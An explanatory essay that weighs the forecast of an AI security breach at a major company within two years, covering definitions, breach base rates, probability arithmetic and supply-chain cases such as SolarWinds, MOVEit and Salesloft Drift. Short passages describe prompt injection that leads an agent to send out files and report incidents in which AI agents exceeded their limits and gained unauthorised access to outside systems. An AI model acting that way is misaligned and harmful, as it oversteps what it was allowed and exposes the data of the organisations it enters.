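# Is an AI security breach at a major company within two years a reasonable forecast? Base rates, disclosure and the record of such predictions

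## The forecast and what would count as its coming true

A common forecast is that a major company will suffer an AI security breach within two years. Security vendors, analysts and journalists repeat it in many wordings, mostly without giving a probability or saying what would prove it wrong. *Predictions 2026*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, gave a typical version: "An agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach". In the forecast's usual wording, "breach", "major", "within" and "AI" are all open to interpretation.

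A security incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organisation's data or systems. A breach is a security incident in which someone or something gains unauthorised access to data or systems. The telecoms company Verizon uses a narrower definition. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party, so it would exclude an intruder who entered a network but provably copied nothing. The choice of definition matters a great deal in some industries and hardly at all in others. By Verizon's definition, 1,300 of 3,809 incidents in finance and insurance were breaches, compared with 1,438 of 1,492 in healthcare.

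"Major" needs a threshold, and a workable one is annual revenue above $1 billion or a valuation above $10 billion. The valuation test includes AI developers that investors value highly before they earn much. Some forecasters use a published list instead. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted in BetaNews' *Cyber experts warn AI will accelerate attacks and overwhelm defenders in 2026*, wrote of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The word "a" matters as much as the threshold, because a breach at any one of many large companies is far more likely than a breach at a company named in advance.

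"Within two years" has no fixed end unless the forecaster gives a date, and the deadline keeps moving if the forecaster repeats the prediction every January. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, written for moderators of that forecasting platform, calls for absolute dates because people may read a question years after it was written. The forecaster also needs to say which event must fall within the two years. The intruder gets in on one day, the company notices on another, and the public finds out later still. The time between the breach and its becoming public is the disclosure lag. Outsiders can usually check only the date a breach becomes public, so the simplest rule is to count it from that date.

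### How AI can be involved

The word "AI" causes the most trouble, because AI can play at least four parts in a breach.

An AI system can be the target of a breach. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) defines an "AI security incident" as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. An attacker might copy a model without its owner's consent, corrupt its training data, or work out from its answers whose records were in that data. The definition also includes potential compromises, such as a weakness that a hired tester finds, which makes it too broad for a forecast about breaches.

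Attackers can also use a company's AI system to reach something else that it has access to. Companies now connect AI agents (models that take actions with software tools over many steps with little human direction) to their mailboxes, databases and code. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, which can get the agent to send out files the attacker could not have opened directly. An attacker can also succeed without giving the agent any instructions. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a security company's classification of AI threats, has a category for coding agents that install a poisoned software package during their ordinary work.

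AI can also be the intruder. Usually a person picks the victim and leaves the break-in to an agent, which Sophos compares to a passenger setting the destination while the AI drives. But a break-in doesn't require a person with bad intentions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

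Last, AI can be the attacker's tool. A model drafts a phishing email, clones a voice or writes part of the malicious code, and a person does the rest. Verizon found attackers using generative AI to choose targets, gain initial access and develop malware. If using AI this way makes a breach an "AI breach", much ordinary cybercrime may qualify.

Forecasters do not agree on which of these they mean. Chris Wheeler, the security chief of the cyber-insurance company Resilience, told SC Media to expect breaches "tied directly to AI: not attacks assisted by AI". The Forrester prediction concerns agents that companies deploy themselves. In its draft Cyber AI Profile, the American standards agency NIST treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate, though overlapping, tasks. Of the nine collections of past incidents that Bieringer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, five mixed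 attacks on AI with attacks that used it. Sophos argues that a headline reporting a 300% rise in AI incidents means nothing if the total includes both a phishing email written by a chatbot and a coding agent that let a backdoor into a company's product.

An AI company can also suffer a breach that doesn't involve AI, because it runs a payroll, an email system and a website like any other firm. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, note that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on a model. If an intruder steals an AI developer's customer list from its billing provider, newspapers may well call it an AI breach, even though the intruder didn't access a model and may not have used one in the attack.

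### Five definitions

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could say whether the event happened. Given "a major company will suffer an AI breach", the clairvoyant would have to ask what the speaker meant. Vague terms cause real disputes. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. By the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

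Five definitions cover most of what people seem to have in mind. The examples are invented.

| Definition | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any AI-related breach | The public learns of a breach at a major company in which AI was the target, the route in, the intruder or the attacker's tool | A caller with a cloned voice talks an airline's help desk into resetting a password, then copies passenger records |
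| 2. AI system breached | An intruder compromises an AI model, an AI application or its data at a major company | A stranger downloads the conversation logs of a bank's customer-service chatbot |
| 3. AI agent as intruder | An AI agent carries out most of the steps of a breach at a major company | A criminal names a retailer; an agent finds the flaw, collects the passwords and copies the card data |
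| 4. Material AI breach | A listed major company reports a breach to investors as material and names an AI system as target or cause | An insurer tells shareholders that attackers took over its claims-handling agent and that the losses are material |
| 5. Weights theft | An outsider steals the trained parameters of a leading company's unreleased or closed model, and the theft is public and confirmed | A foreign intelligence service copies the files of an unreleased model, and the developer confirms it |

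For *any AI-related breach*, a credible public account of AI's role is enough, whether it comes from the company, a prosecutor or a security firm that investigated. That role is hard to prove, because a phishing email, for example, does not show whether a person or a model wrote it, and the victim may have little reason to find out. The number of breaches counted this way will depend partly on how readily people attach the term "AI" to attacks.

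An incident counts as *AI system breached* only if a company statement, a regulator's notice or a technical report shows that the intruder compromised the chatbot, the model or its data store. The theft of chat logs counts, but the theft of an AI developer's payroll data does not. An assistant that follows an attacker's hidden instructions also counts, because the attacker has compromised the assistant itself.

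For *AI agent as intruder*, investigators have to establish whether a person or an agent did the work. The best evidence is a record of the intruder's actions together with a statement from whoever ran the model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes a case with both. The phrase "most of the steps" will still be hard to apply. Sophos notes that a person may get into the network by hand and pass the rest to an agent, and two investigators could reasonably disagree about how many steps each one took.

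A *material AI breach* is easier to verify than any of these, because the evidence is a single document, the company's report to investors. "Material" means, roughly, important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Metaculus advises against questions that depend on somebody choosing particular words, because people under pressure soften what they say, but it makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms. "Material" is a formal term. The AI half of the condition is harder to verify, because the company's lawyers largely decide whether the report names an AI system or mentions only "unauthorised activity".

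*Weights theft* is the strictest. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model without paying to train it. Two questions on the prediction market Manifold require different evidence of such a theft. The first, on whether a leading developer will report one before 2027, requires a disclosure by Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic itself. The second, on whether a theft will be publicly traced to Russian attackers by the end of 2029, can be settled by an attribution from a listed government, a statement by the victim or a security firm's report if a major news outlet corroborates it. Investigative journalism is also enough if it has several independent sources. Stolen code and training data are excluded, and an unfinished model counts only if its training was at least 70% complete.

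Distillation, in which a rival queries a model many times and trains a copy on the answers, does not count as weights theft because it reproduces the model's behaviour without taking the weights. Nor does an employee taking the files, because the employee is not an outsider. Nobody can rely on the law to bring a theft to light. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote California's SB 53, which lists unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only where it "results in death or bodily injury". A theft that physically harms nobody therefore falls outside that clause. New York has adopted the same definition.

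The definitions range from loose to strict. Any event that meets one of the four stricter definitions also meets the loosest, but it may not meet the other three. For example, an agent that breaks into an ordinary customer database meets *AI agent as intruder* but not *AI system breached*.

### Base rates, calibration and what a forecast is worth

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group over a defined time, and the group is called the reference class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers follow 200 large companies for five years and record ten AI-related breaches. That makes 1,000 company-years and a base rate of 1% per company per year. If 20 of the companies make software and had five of the ten breaches, the software makers account for 100 company-years and their base rate is 5%. A software maker belongs to both groups, so its estimated chance of a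 breach over two years is about 2% using the first rate and 10% using the second. No formula determines which class is right. The narrower group resembles the company more closely, but its rate is less certain because it is based on only five breaches.

The base rate also depends heavily on how one counts breaches, though the yes-or-no forecast does not. If all five software makers were breached through a single compromised supplier, that might count as five breaches or one. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures among the unsolved problems of recording AI incidents.

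If the rate holds steady and breaches occur independently, the chance that at least one of the 200 companies suffers a breach within two years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. This is the forecast for "a major company"; the same data give 2% for a company drawn at random.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the things called 10% likely occurs. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the 200 companies a 2% chance of a breach over the next two years, and another gives the 20 software makers 10% and the other 180 companies 1%. If four companies then suffer a breach, two of them software makers, both forecasters are well calibrated, but an insurer setting prices would learn much more from the second, who identified the riskier companies. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes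 the same point about rain. A forecaster who always states the base rate is calibrated, but more refined ("sharper") predictions would let people fit their decisions to their needs.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters when it rains on half the days. One is certain and right every day, and the other always says 50%. They are equally well calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 1/4.

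A forecast that is almost sure to come true can score very well and still be of little use, because anyone who knew the base rate already expected the event. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people who set forecasting questions, gives the example of asking whether global investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion in 2020. It also warns of outcomes that meet a question's wording but not its intent, as when a question about deadly incidents in the disputed South China Sea resolves "yes" because a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. The AI breach forecast is open to both problems. Even if the speaker and the audience both have in mind the theft of a frontier model, the speaker can claim success after someone uses a cloned voice to fool an airline's help desk.

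The remedy is to test the forecast twice under each definition. The first test uses the incidents of 2023 to 2026 and shows when someone who made the forecast would have been right, although anyone writing definitions in late 2026 already knows many of the incidents they will cover. The second test runs from December 2026 to December 2028, without the benefit of hindsight, and needs a separate probability for each definition.

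## How often a large company is breached

Estimates of how often companies suffer security incidents mostly come from lists of incidents that became public. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, uses one of the longest lists, with more than 150,000 incidents drawn from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. The study covers 2008 to 2024, when the number of incidents becoming public rose from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000.

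Cyentia attributes the early part of that rise partly to new laws that made companies disclose breaches, rather than to more attacks. The count levelled off from about 2013 and rose again from about 2019 with the spread of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Because the count doesn't show how likely any one company is to suffer an incident, Cyentia also built a model to estimate this. In the model, a typical organisation's chance of at least one incident in the next twelve months rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024.

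The 9.3% covers security incidents of every kind, including website outages, lost laptops and files an employee left open to the public. In the 2022 edition, nearly half of all events were intrusions into systems. The rate for breaches alone would therefore be lower than 9.3%. It would probably still be more than half of that figure, because ransomware attacks, which Cyentia counts separately, usually begin with an intrusion too.

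### How the model works, and why it runs high

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022) explains the method more fully. Cyentia divided ten years of data into overlapping twelve-month windows (January to December, February to January and so on) and counted each organisation's incidents in each window. This gives up to 107 observations per organisation instead of ten, but they provide less information than 107 separate years would because neighbouring windows share eleven months.

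Cyentia then looked for a probability distribution that matched the counts. The simplest candidate, the Poisson distribution, is for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. It did not fit because some organisations have far more incidents than others, but a version that gives each organisation its own rate did. Under Cyentia's published parameters, the median organisation has about 0.10 incidents a year, and one a standard deviation above it has about 0.24. For the 2025 edition, Cyentia let the rates change over time and differ by industry and revenue.

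The weak point of this estimate is its denominator. Nobody knows how many organisations in the world could have had an incident, so the 2025 edition counts only those already in the database, all of which have had at least one. Cyentia acknowledges that this makes the rate an upper bound, but defends the choice by arguing that organisations prone to incidents have probably had one already.

In 2022 Cyentia also published a lower bound, for which it divided by all registered American firms of a given size. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) had used a similar count of registered businesses. The editions give these annual chances of at least one incident:

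| Annual revenue | 2020 edition | 2022 edition, lower bound | 2022 edition, upper bound | 2025 edition, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.3% | 2.2% | 13.0% | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 11.7% | 6.6% | 17.0% | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 25.5% | 14.2% | 21.9% | 2.49 |
| More than $100 billion | 89.3% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 3.46 |

The bias is smaller for larger companies. For firms with revenue of $10 million to $100 million, which the table omits, the upper bound is 25 times the lower. For firms just above the $1 billion threshold for a major company, it is 2.6 times the lower. Above $100 billion the two bounds match, presumably because nearly every company of that size is in the database. If the median in the 2025 edition is close to 9.3%, the multiples give annual rates of about 11%, 23% and 32% for the three largest groups,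 similar to the 2022 upper bounds.

The figures for companies that earn more than $100 billion are less reliable than they look. The 2020 edition gives 89% in its chart but "just over 75%" in its text, and the edition two years later gives 29%. Few companies are that large, and the drop is more likely to reflect the change of method than a real fall in breaches.

The 2025 edition also gives two figures for the fall in risk to these companies since 2008, 50% in the list of key findings and "a third" in the main text. Over the same period, the risk to small firms more than doubled. Cyentia has no data on the causes, but suggests that attackers turned to easier targets while large companies spent more on security. The near-quadrupling of a typical organisation's risk is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a company with revenue above $100 billion.

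Large companies may have more known breaches partly because the press and regulators watch them more closely. Cyentia acknowledged in 2020 that large firms might not suffer more incidents, only more that become known. This distinction doesn't affect a forecast that counts public breaches.

### Repeat victims

The Fortune 1000 is a fixed list of the thousand largest American companies by revenue, so it avoids the denominator problem. In 2020 Cyentia found that over 60% of these companies had at least one public incident in ten years. If every company had the same risk p each year, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.6, and p is about 9%. This is close to 9.3% only by coincidence, because that figure describes a typical organisation of any size in 2024.

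But Cyentia also measured the yearly rate directly and found it was 24.5%. If every company had faced that risk each year, about 94% would have had an incident within the decade. Both measurements can be right only if some companies had repeated incidents while others had none.

Size accounts for some of this. The 250 largest companies on the list had a 45.5% chance of an incident in a given year, and the 250 smallest had a 10.5% chance. But if all the companies within each quarter of the list, ranked by size, had faced the same risk, about 86% of the list would still have had an incident in ten years. Something other than revenue, such as the kind of data a company holds or the number of its subsidiaries, must make some companies more prone to incidents than others of similar size.

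Thefts and exposures of personal data, a narrower class of event, show the same concentration. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) matched breaches from 2006 to 2015 to 4,950 companies listed on American stock exchanges and found 735 breaches at only 400 of them. Nine of the ten largest companies had at least one breach, and the bank HSBC had 17. The frequency of breaches rose with a company's market value to the power 0.6, so a company worth ten times as much as another had about four times as many breaches.

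Those 735 breaches amount to about 1.6 per 100 companies a year, far below Cyentia's rates. Most listed companies are much smaller than the Fortune 1000, and many of Cyentia's incidents exposed no personal data. ISS-Corporate's more recent *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) studied 176 incidents at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American stocks. Each incident affected at least 10,000 people, and the study used share prices from 2022 to 2024. If the incidents are spread over all three years, the rate is similar, at about 2 per 100 companies a year. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because ISS-Corporate relied on the reporting rules of particular states.

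### Why a few breaches are so much larger than the rest

Breach sizes are heavy-tailed. Most breaches are small, but enormous ones are far more common than they would be under a bell curve, and a few of them account for most of the records lost. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the chance of a breach exposing at least V identities is proportional to 1/V⁰·⁷, so breaches of ten million identities or more are about a fifth as common as breaches of one million or more.

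When the exponent is below 1, the average breach size is of little use, because the formula has no finite mean unless something caps the size of a breach. Each new record-breaking breach raises the observed average. Wheatley and colleagues found a cap of roughly 200 million records in 2015 and expected it to grow by half in five years, but later data included a breach of three billion records.

Researchers disagree about the shape of the distribution of breach sizes. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed 2,253 American breaches with known sizes and fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. Wheatley and colleagues looked only at breaches of more than 50,000 records and preferred a power law with a maximum. The choice hardly matters for large breaches, since Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches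 in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, tried both on recent hacks and could not tell them apart statistically.

A big breach within a year can be almost certain or unlikely, depending on how many records count as "big". Edwards and colleagues used their model to forecast American breaches in the year from 15 September 2015. They put the chance of at least one breach of a million records or more at 99.3%. The chance was 75.6% for five million, 53.6% for ten million, and 9.8% for 80 million, the size of a then-recent theft from the health insurer Anthem.

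Financial losses are just as uneven. In the 2025 edition, half of the incidents with a known loss at companies with revenue above $10 billion cost less than $2.2 million, but one in twenty cost more than $266 million. Such figures cover only incidents with a published loss, which were 1,893 of about 77,000 in the 2022 edition.

Extrapolating from so few cases can go wrong. In 2020 Cyentia estimated that a Fortune 1000 company has a 6% chance of losing $100 million or more to cyber incidents in a year, which implies about 60 such companies every year. But the loss data in Cyentia's 2022 report, covering organisations of every size over ten years, contain only about 95 incidents that cost more than $52 million. Unpublished losses may explain part of the gap, but 6% looks too high.

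### Whether breaches are becoming more frequent

Edwards and colleagues found no trend in either the number or the size of American breaches between 2005 and 2015, although security companies were reporting alarming increases. One company reported that the number of breaches had risen 62% in a year and the number of exposed records 493%, or 282% after a correction to one large case. To test whether chance could explain such jumps, they simulated thousands of years of breaches from a model with no trend. The number of breaches rose by 62% in 14% of the simulated year-to-year changes, and the number of records rose by 282% in nearly 18%. A large increase in a single year may therefore be due to chance rather than a rising rate of breaches.

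Wheatley and colleagues had two more years of data in their 2019 paper and separated hacks by outsiders from lost devices and accidental disclosures. The total number of large breaches was still flat, but the number of hacks exposing more than 10,000 records had grown by about 8% a year, and the number exposing more than a million by 19%. Both results can be true because growth in one kind of breach can be hidden in a total that includes others. The results do not cover the years after 2017, when ransomware pushed up Cyentia's count.

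Over two years, this growth affects the forecast less than the choice of reference class does. Growth of 19% a year raises the breach rate by about 42% in that time, but for a company with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, the upper bound is 160% higher than the lower bound.

### The chance of at least one breach among many companies

Let p be the chance that a company suffers an incident in one year. It gets through the year without one with probability 1 − p. If every year carries the same risk, independently of the others, the company gets through t years with probability (1 − p)^t. If n companies all run this risk independently, they all get through with probability (1 − p)^(n × t). In every other case at least one of them has an incident, so

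P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t).

An annual breach probability of 9% is reasonable for a company just above the $1 billion threshold, since it lies between Cyentia's two bounds. For one company named in advance, the chance of a breach over two years is then 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. The chance that at least one of 100 such companies is breached is 1 − 0.91²⁰⁰, which leaves a chance of about six in a billion that none is.

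Even if the rate were only 1% a year, the chance of at least one incident among the 100 companies within two years would be 87%. The Fortune 1000 alone contains ten times as many companies, so a security incident at some major company within two years is almost certain.

The forecast is informative only because some of its words, chiefly "AI" and "serious", exclude most incidents. For 100 companies over two years, the chance of at least one qualifying incident is 50% when p is about 0.35%. Lowering p from 9% to 0.35% would require the extra conditions to exclude about 96% of incidents. The next table uses invented shares to show how the two-year probability falls as fewer incidents count.

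| Share of incidents that count | Chance per company per year | One named company | Any of 100 companies | Any of 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | 17% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.09% | 0.2% | 16% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009% | 0.02% | 1.8% | 16% |

If a breach counts as serious only when it affects at least 10,000 people, ISS-Corporate's count suggests a rate of about 2% a year, and the chance of at least one serious breach among 100 companies in two years is still 98%. If one in ten of these breaches also involved AI (again an invented share), the chance would be 33% for 100 companies and 98% for 1,000. The forecast therefore depends more on the share of breaches that involve AI and the number of companies that count as major than on whether p is 7% or 17%.

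### Are breaches independent?

The formula assumes that a company's incidents are independent, but the repeat victims in the Fortune 1000 show that a company that had an incident last year is more likely to have one this year. The resulting error was large over ten years but is small over two. If every Fortune 1000 company had the average annual risk of 24.5%, a company drawn at random would have a 43% chance of an incident within two years. Using separate rates for the four quarters of the list lowers this only to 41%.

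For a given average risk, a group of companies is slightly more likely to have at least one incident if the risk varies between them. If two companies each have a 9% risk, the probability that both avoid an incident is 0.91 × 0.91, or 82.8%. If one has a 17% risk and the other 1%, the average is still 9%, but the probability that both avoid an incident falls to 0.83 × 0.99, or 82.2%.

Shared causes are more of a problem, because a single attack can reach many companies through a common supplier. A ransomware attack on the software company Blackbaud in 2020 led to incidents at over 800 organisations, by Cyentia's count. Baker (2020), in *Policy Implications Of Faulty Risk Models And How To Fix Them*, reported 813 incidents that had each affected several parties. When breaches come in batches like this, the chance of a period with no breach is higher for the same yearly average.

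There is strong statistical evidence that breaches come in batches, at least when breaches of all sizes are counted together. If breaches were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the number announced each day would follow a Poisson distribution, which Edwards and colleagues tested and decisively rejected. Companies announcing breaches on Fridays or before holidays to avoid attention could also produce this pattern, as could a mixture of attackers working at different rates. Breaches of 500,000 records or more did fit a Poisson distribution, but Edwards and colleagues caution that events this rare would look much the same whether or not they clustered.

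Wheatley and colleagues measured the clustering of hacks in their 2019 paper. In a Poisson distribution the variance of the counts equals their mean. In their six-monthly counts of hacks above 10,000 records, the variance was twice the mean in 2005 and 3.5 times the mean by 2017. They used the negative binomial distribution, which allows for this extra variation. With an expected number of incidents m and a variance r times the mean, it gives

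P(at least one) = 1 − r^(−m/(r − 1)).

At 9% a year, 100 large companies can expect about 18 incidents in two years. The chance of at least one is 99.99% with r at 3.5, and still 99% with r at 10, which is far more clustering than Wheatley and colleagues found. At least one incident among the 100 is therefore nearly certain even if incidents are not independent.

The assumption of independence matters much more for rarer events. If only one incident in ten counts, the 100 companies can expect 1.8 incidents in two years, and the independent formula gives an 84% chance of at least one. With r at 3.5, that chance falls to 59%. Breaches that involve AI might cluster less than this if each one exploits something particular to the victim, or more if many companies buy the same few AI tools and an attacker finds a flaw in one of them.

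## Software and cloud incidents that hit many companies at once

Hundreds of companies can suffer a breach in the same week because they all depend on the same supplier. A third-party breach reaches a company through a supplier or through software it uses. According to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026), Verizon separates suppliers into those whose software a company runs, those that store its data, and those with a connection into its systems. An attacker who finds a flaw in the software, or steals the keys to the connection, can often repeat the attack on every customer with little extra work.

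Because of such suppliers, breaches at different companies are not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a breach over two years. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. If all the risk comes from a single supplier that serves all 100, the chance is only 1%, but then all 100 are breached together. The average number of breaches is one in both cases. If half of each company's risk comes from the supplier and half from its own weaknesses, the chance of at least one breach is about 40% (1 − 0.995 × 0.995¹⁰⁰).

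A supplier with hundreds of large customers therefore gives the forecast closer to one chance of coming true than hundreds. It makes more sense to ask how often attackers succeed against such suppliers, since at least one of each supplier's customers will almost certainly be a major company.

### Four cases

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), an audit for the US Congress, Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and, in February 2020, began planting malicious code in a file that went into Orion's updates. Customers could download these updates from late March to early June. The code lay dormant for about two weeks and then contacted the attackers, who decided which customers to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers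 could have received an infected update, but that the attackers compromised fewer than 100. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims.

The SolarWinds attack became public in December 2020. The company's chief executive dated the first intrusion to as early as January 2019, while New York's financial regulator dated it to around September 2019, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. The delay between the first intrusion and public disclosure was therefore about 15 to 23 months.

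The criminal group Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, before its maker, Progress Software, had a fix. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* dates the thefts to at least 27 May 2023, four days before Progress published a warning and a fix. Cl0p took data from hundreds of installations, but because many of them held other organisations' data, 2,773 organisations were known victims by June 2024. Some victims had a vendor whose contractor had a subcontractor that used MOVEit. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attack had reached 84% of the known victims through a vendor.

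In 2024, attackers stole data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud data-storage company, by logging in with the customers' passwords rather than breaking into Snowflake itself. Malware had collected the passwords from infected computers, and some were several years old. They still worked on their own because the customers had not turned on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The earliest evidence of the attacks dates from 14 April, and the bank Santander announced a breach on 14 May. In June, Google's security firm Mandiant said that up to 165 organisations might have lost data, as CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* reported. Although no single password opened all the accounts, the customers shared a platform that did not require multi-factor authentication, and one criminal group exploited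 this.

Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, owns Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. An intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025, according to The Record, and later stole tokens from Drift's cloud systems. A token is a digital key that lets one program into another without a password, and these tokens gave access to the customer records that Drift's users kept with the software company Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the copying of records to between 8 August and at least 18 August. The thief then searched the records for passwords and cloud keys that might open more systems. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and Google published its findings on 26 August.

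A Google analyst told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected by the attack. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected.

| Case | Organisations exposed | Organisations known or estimated to be victims | From intrusion to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (2020) | Nearly 18,000 | Fewer than 100 | 15 to 23 months |
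| MOVEit (2023) | No firm figure | 2,773 | 4 days |
| Snowflake customers (2024) | Up to 165 | No firm figure | 30 days to Santander's announcement |
| Salesloft Drift (2025) | More than 700 | 22 confirmed by September 2025 | 5 to 6 months from the supplier's breach, 18 days from the first known theft of records |

The delays probably differ so much because spies gain by staying hidden, while extortionists have to tell their victims. If spies broke into an AI supplier in January 2027 and stayed hidden for 23 months, the public would find out in December 2028, just as a two-year forecast made in December 2026 ran out.

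### Was Drift an AI breach?

The Drift thefts count as *any AI-related breach* because the attackers got in through an AI chatbot's connection to its customers' records, and some of those customers were major companies. Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft’s GitHub in March* names Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, each worth far more than $10 billion. It also names Google, but Larsen and colleagues at Google wrote that the company had not been a Drift customer.

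The thefts probably don't count as *AI system breached*, though this is less clear. The compromised chatbot service belonged to Salesloft, which is too small to be a major company, and the larger companies lost sales and support records in Salesforce. Someone could argue otherwise if they regard a company's chatbot connection as part of its own AI application.

The other three definitions are easier to rule out. Nothing published suggests that an AI agent carried out the attack, no victim is known to have told investors that the chatbot caused material losses, and nobody stole a model's weights. The chatbot's AI played no part in the theft. The thief could have done the same with tokens from an ordinary web form that had the same access to Salesforce.

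### How often attacks of this size occur

The table below includes deliberate attacks that reached organisations through one shared supplier, product or flaw, if public accounts indicate that they affected or exposed at least 100 organisations. Each attack appears under the year it became public.

| Years | Attacks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | None found | 0 |
| 2017–18 | WannaCry, NotPetya | 2 |
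| 2019–20 | Blackbaud, SolarWinds | 2 |
| 2021–22 | Microsoft Exchange, Kaseya | 2 |
| 2023–24 | MOVEit, Snowflake customers, Change Healthcare, CDK | 4 |
| 2025–26 (to November) | Salesloft Drift, LiteLLM, Optimizely | 3 |

WannaCry and NotPetya were malware that spread on their own from one network to another. In 2021, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers, which put about 400,000 customers at risk. Attackers that year also exploited flaws in Kaseya's software for managing computers remotely and used it to spread ransomware to up to 1,500 businesses. Change Healthcare processes American medical payments, and CDK supplies software to car dealers.

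The two attacks of 2026 should be interpreted with more caution. One involved LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to AI models, and its victims included the AI company Mercor. Installing a poisoned version was enough to leak a company's cloud keys, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. The security company CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations but stressed that exposure did not prove compromise, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. The other involved Optimizely, which companies use to test changes to their websites. On 16 November, attackers used a flaw in its sign-up process to insert malicious code into customers' projects. The newsletter article *The Vendor Script That Turned on Its Customers* (MKUltraman, 2026) puts the number of affected organisations at 178.

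The rule leaves out the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in 2024, because it was not an attack. It also leaves out the theft from customers of the data company Qubole, which hit just over a dozen organisations (Arghire, 2026, *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack*). Cl0p's earlier attacks on the file-transfer products Accellion and GoAnywhere are missing because they lack a firm victim count. The total is a minimum, since a longer search would certainly add more cases, especially attacks on flaws in widely used server software. The increase after 2022 may partly reflect better reporting.

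Thirteen attacks in just under twelve years is about 1.1 a year, or 2.2 in two years. If they occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in any two years is about 89%. However, the count depends on how "exposed" is defined. Counting only attacks with confirmed intrusions at 100 or more organisations would remove SolarWinds, Snowflake, Drift and LiteLLM, leaving at most nine attacks, or about 1.5 in two years, and a chance of about 78%.

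*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) independently lists cyber catastrophes, using financial loss instead of the number of victims. Each event on the list hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. MOVEit is the only one of the four cases above that is included. For 2015–2024, the list has the CrowdStrike failure and five attacks, an average of one attack per two-year window. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one attack per window would be 63%, but all five came in 2017 and 2023–24, so three of the five windows had none. With so few events, this clustering could be chance. The longer record doesn't show a steady rise either, since 14 of the 24 events on the list date from 1998 to 2004.

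### How far the damage spreads

Most third-party breaches are much smaller than these. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, published in 2021, examined 50 of the largest incidents that spread from one organisation to others. The median incident reached 31 other organisations and the largest reached 800. At least half of these large incidents would therefore fall short of a threshold of 100 organisations.

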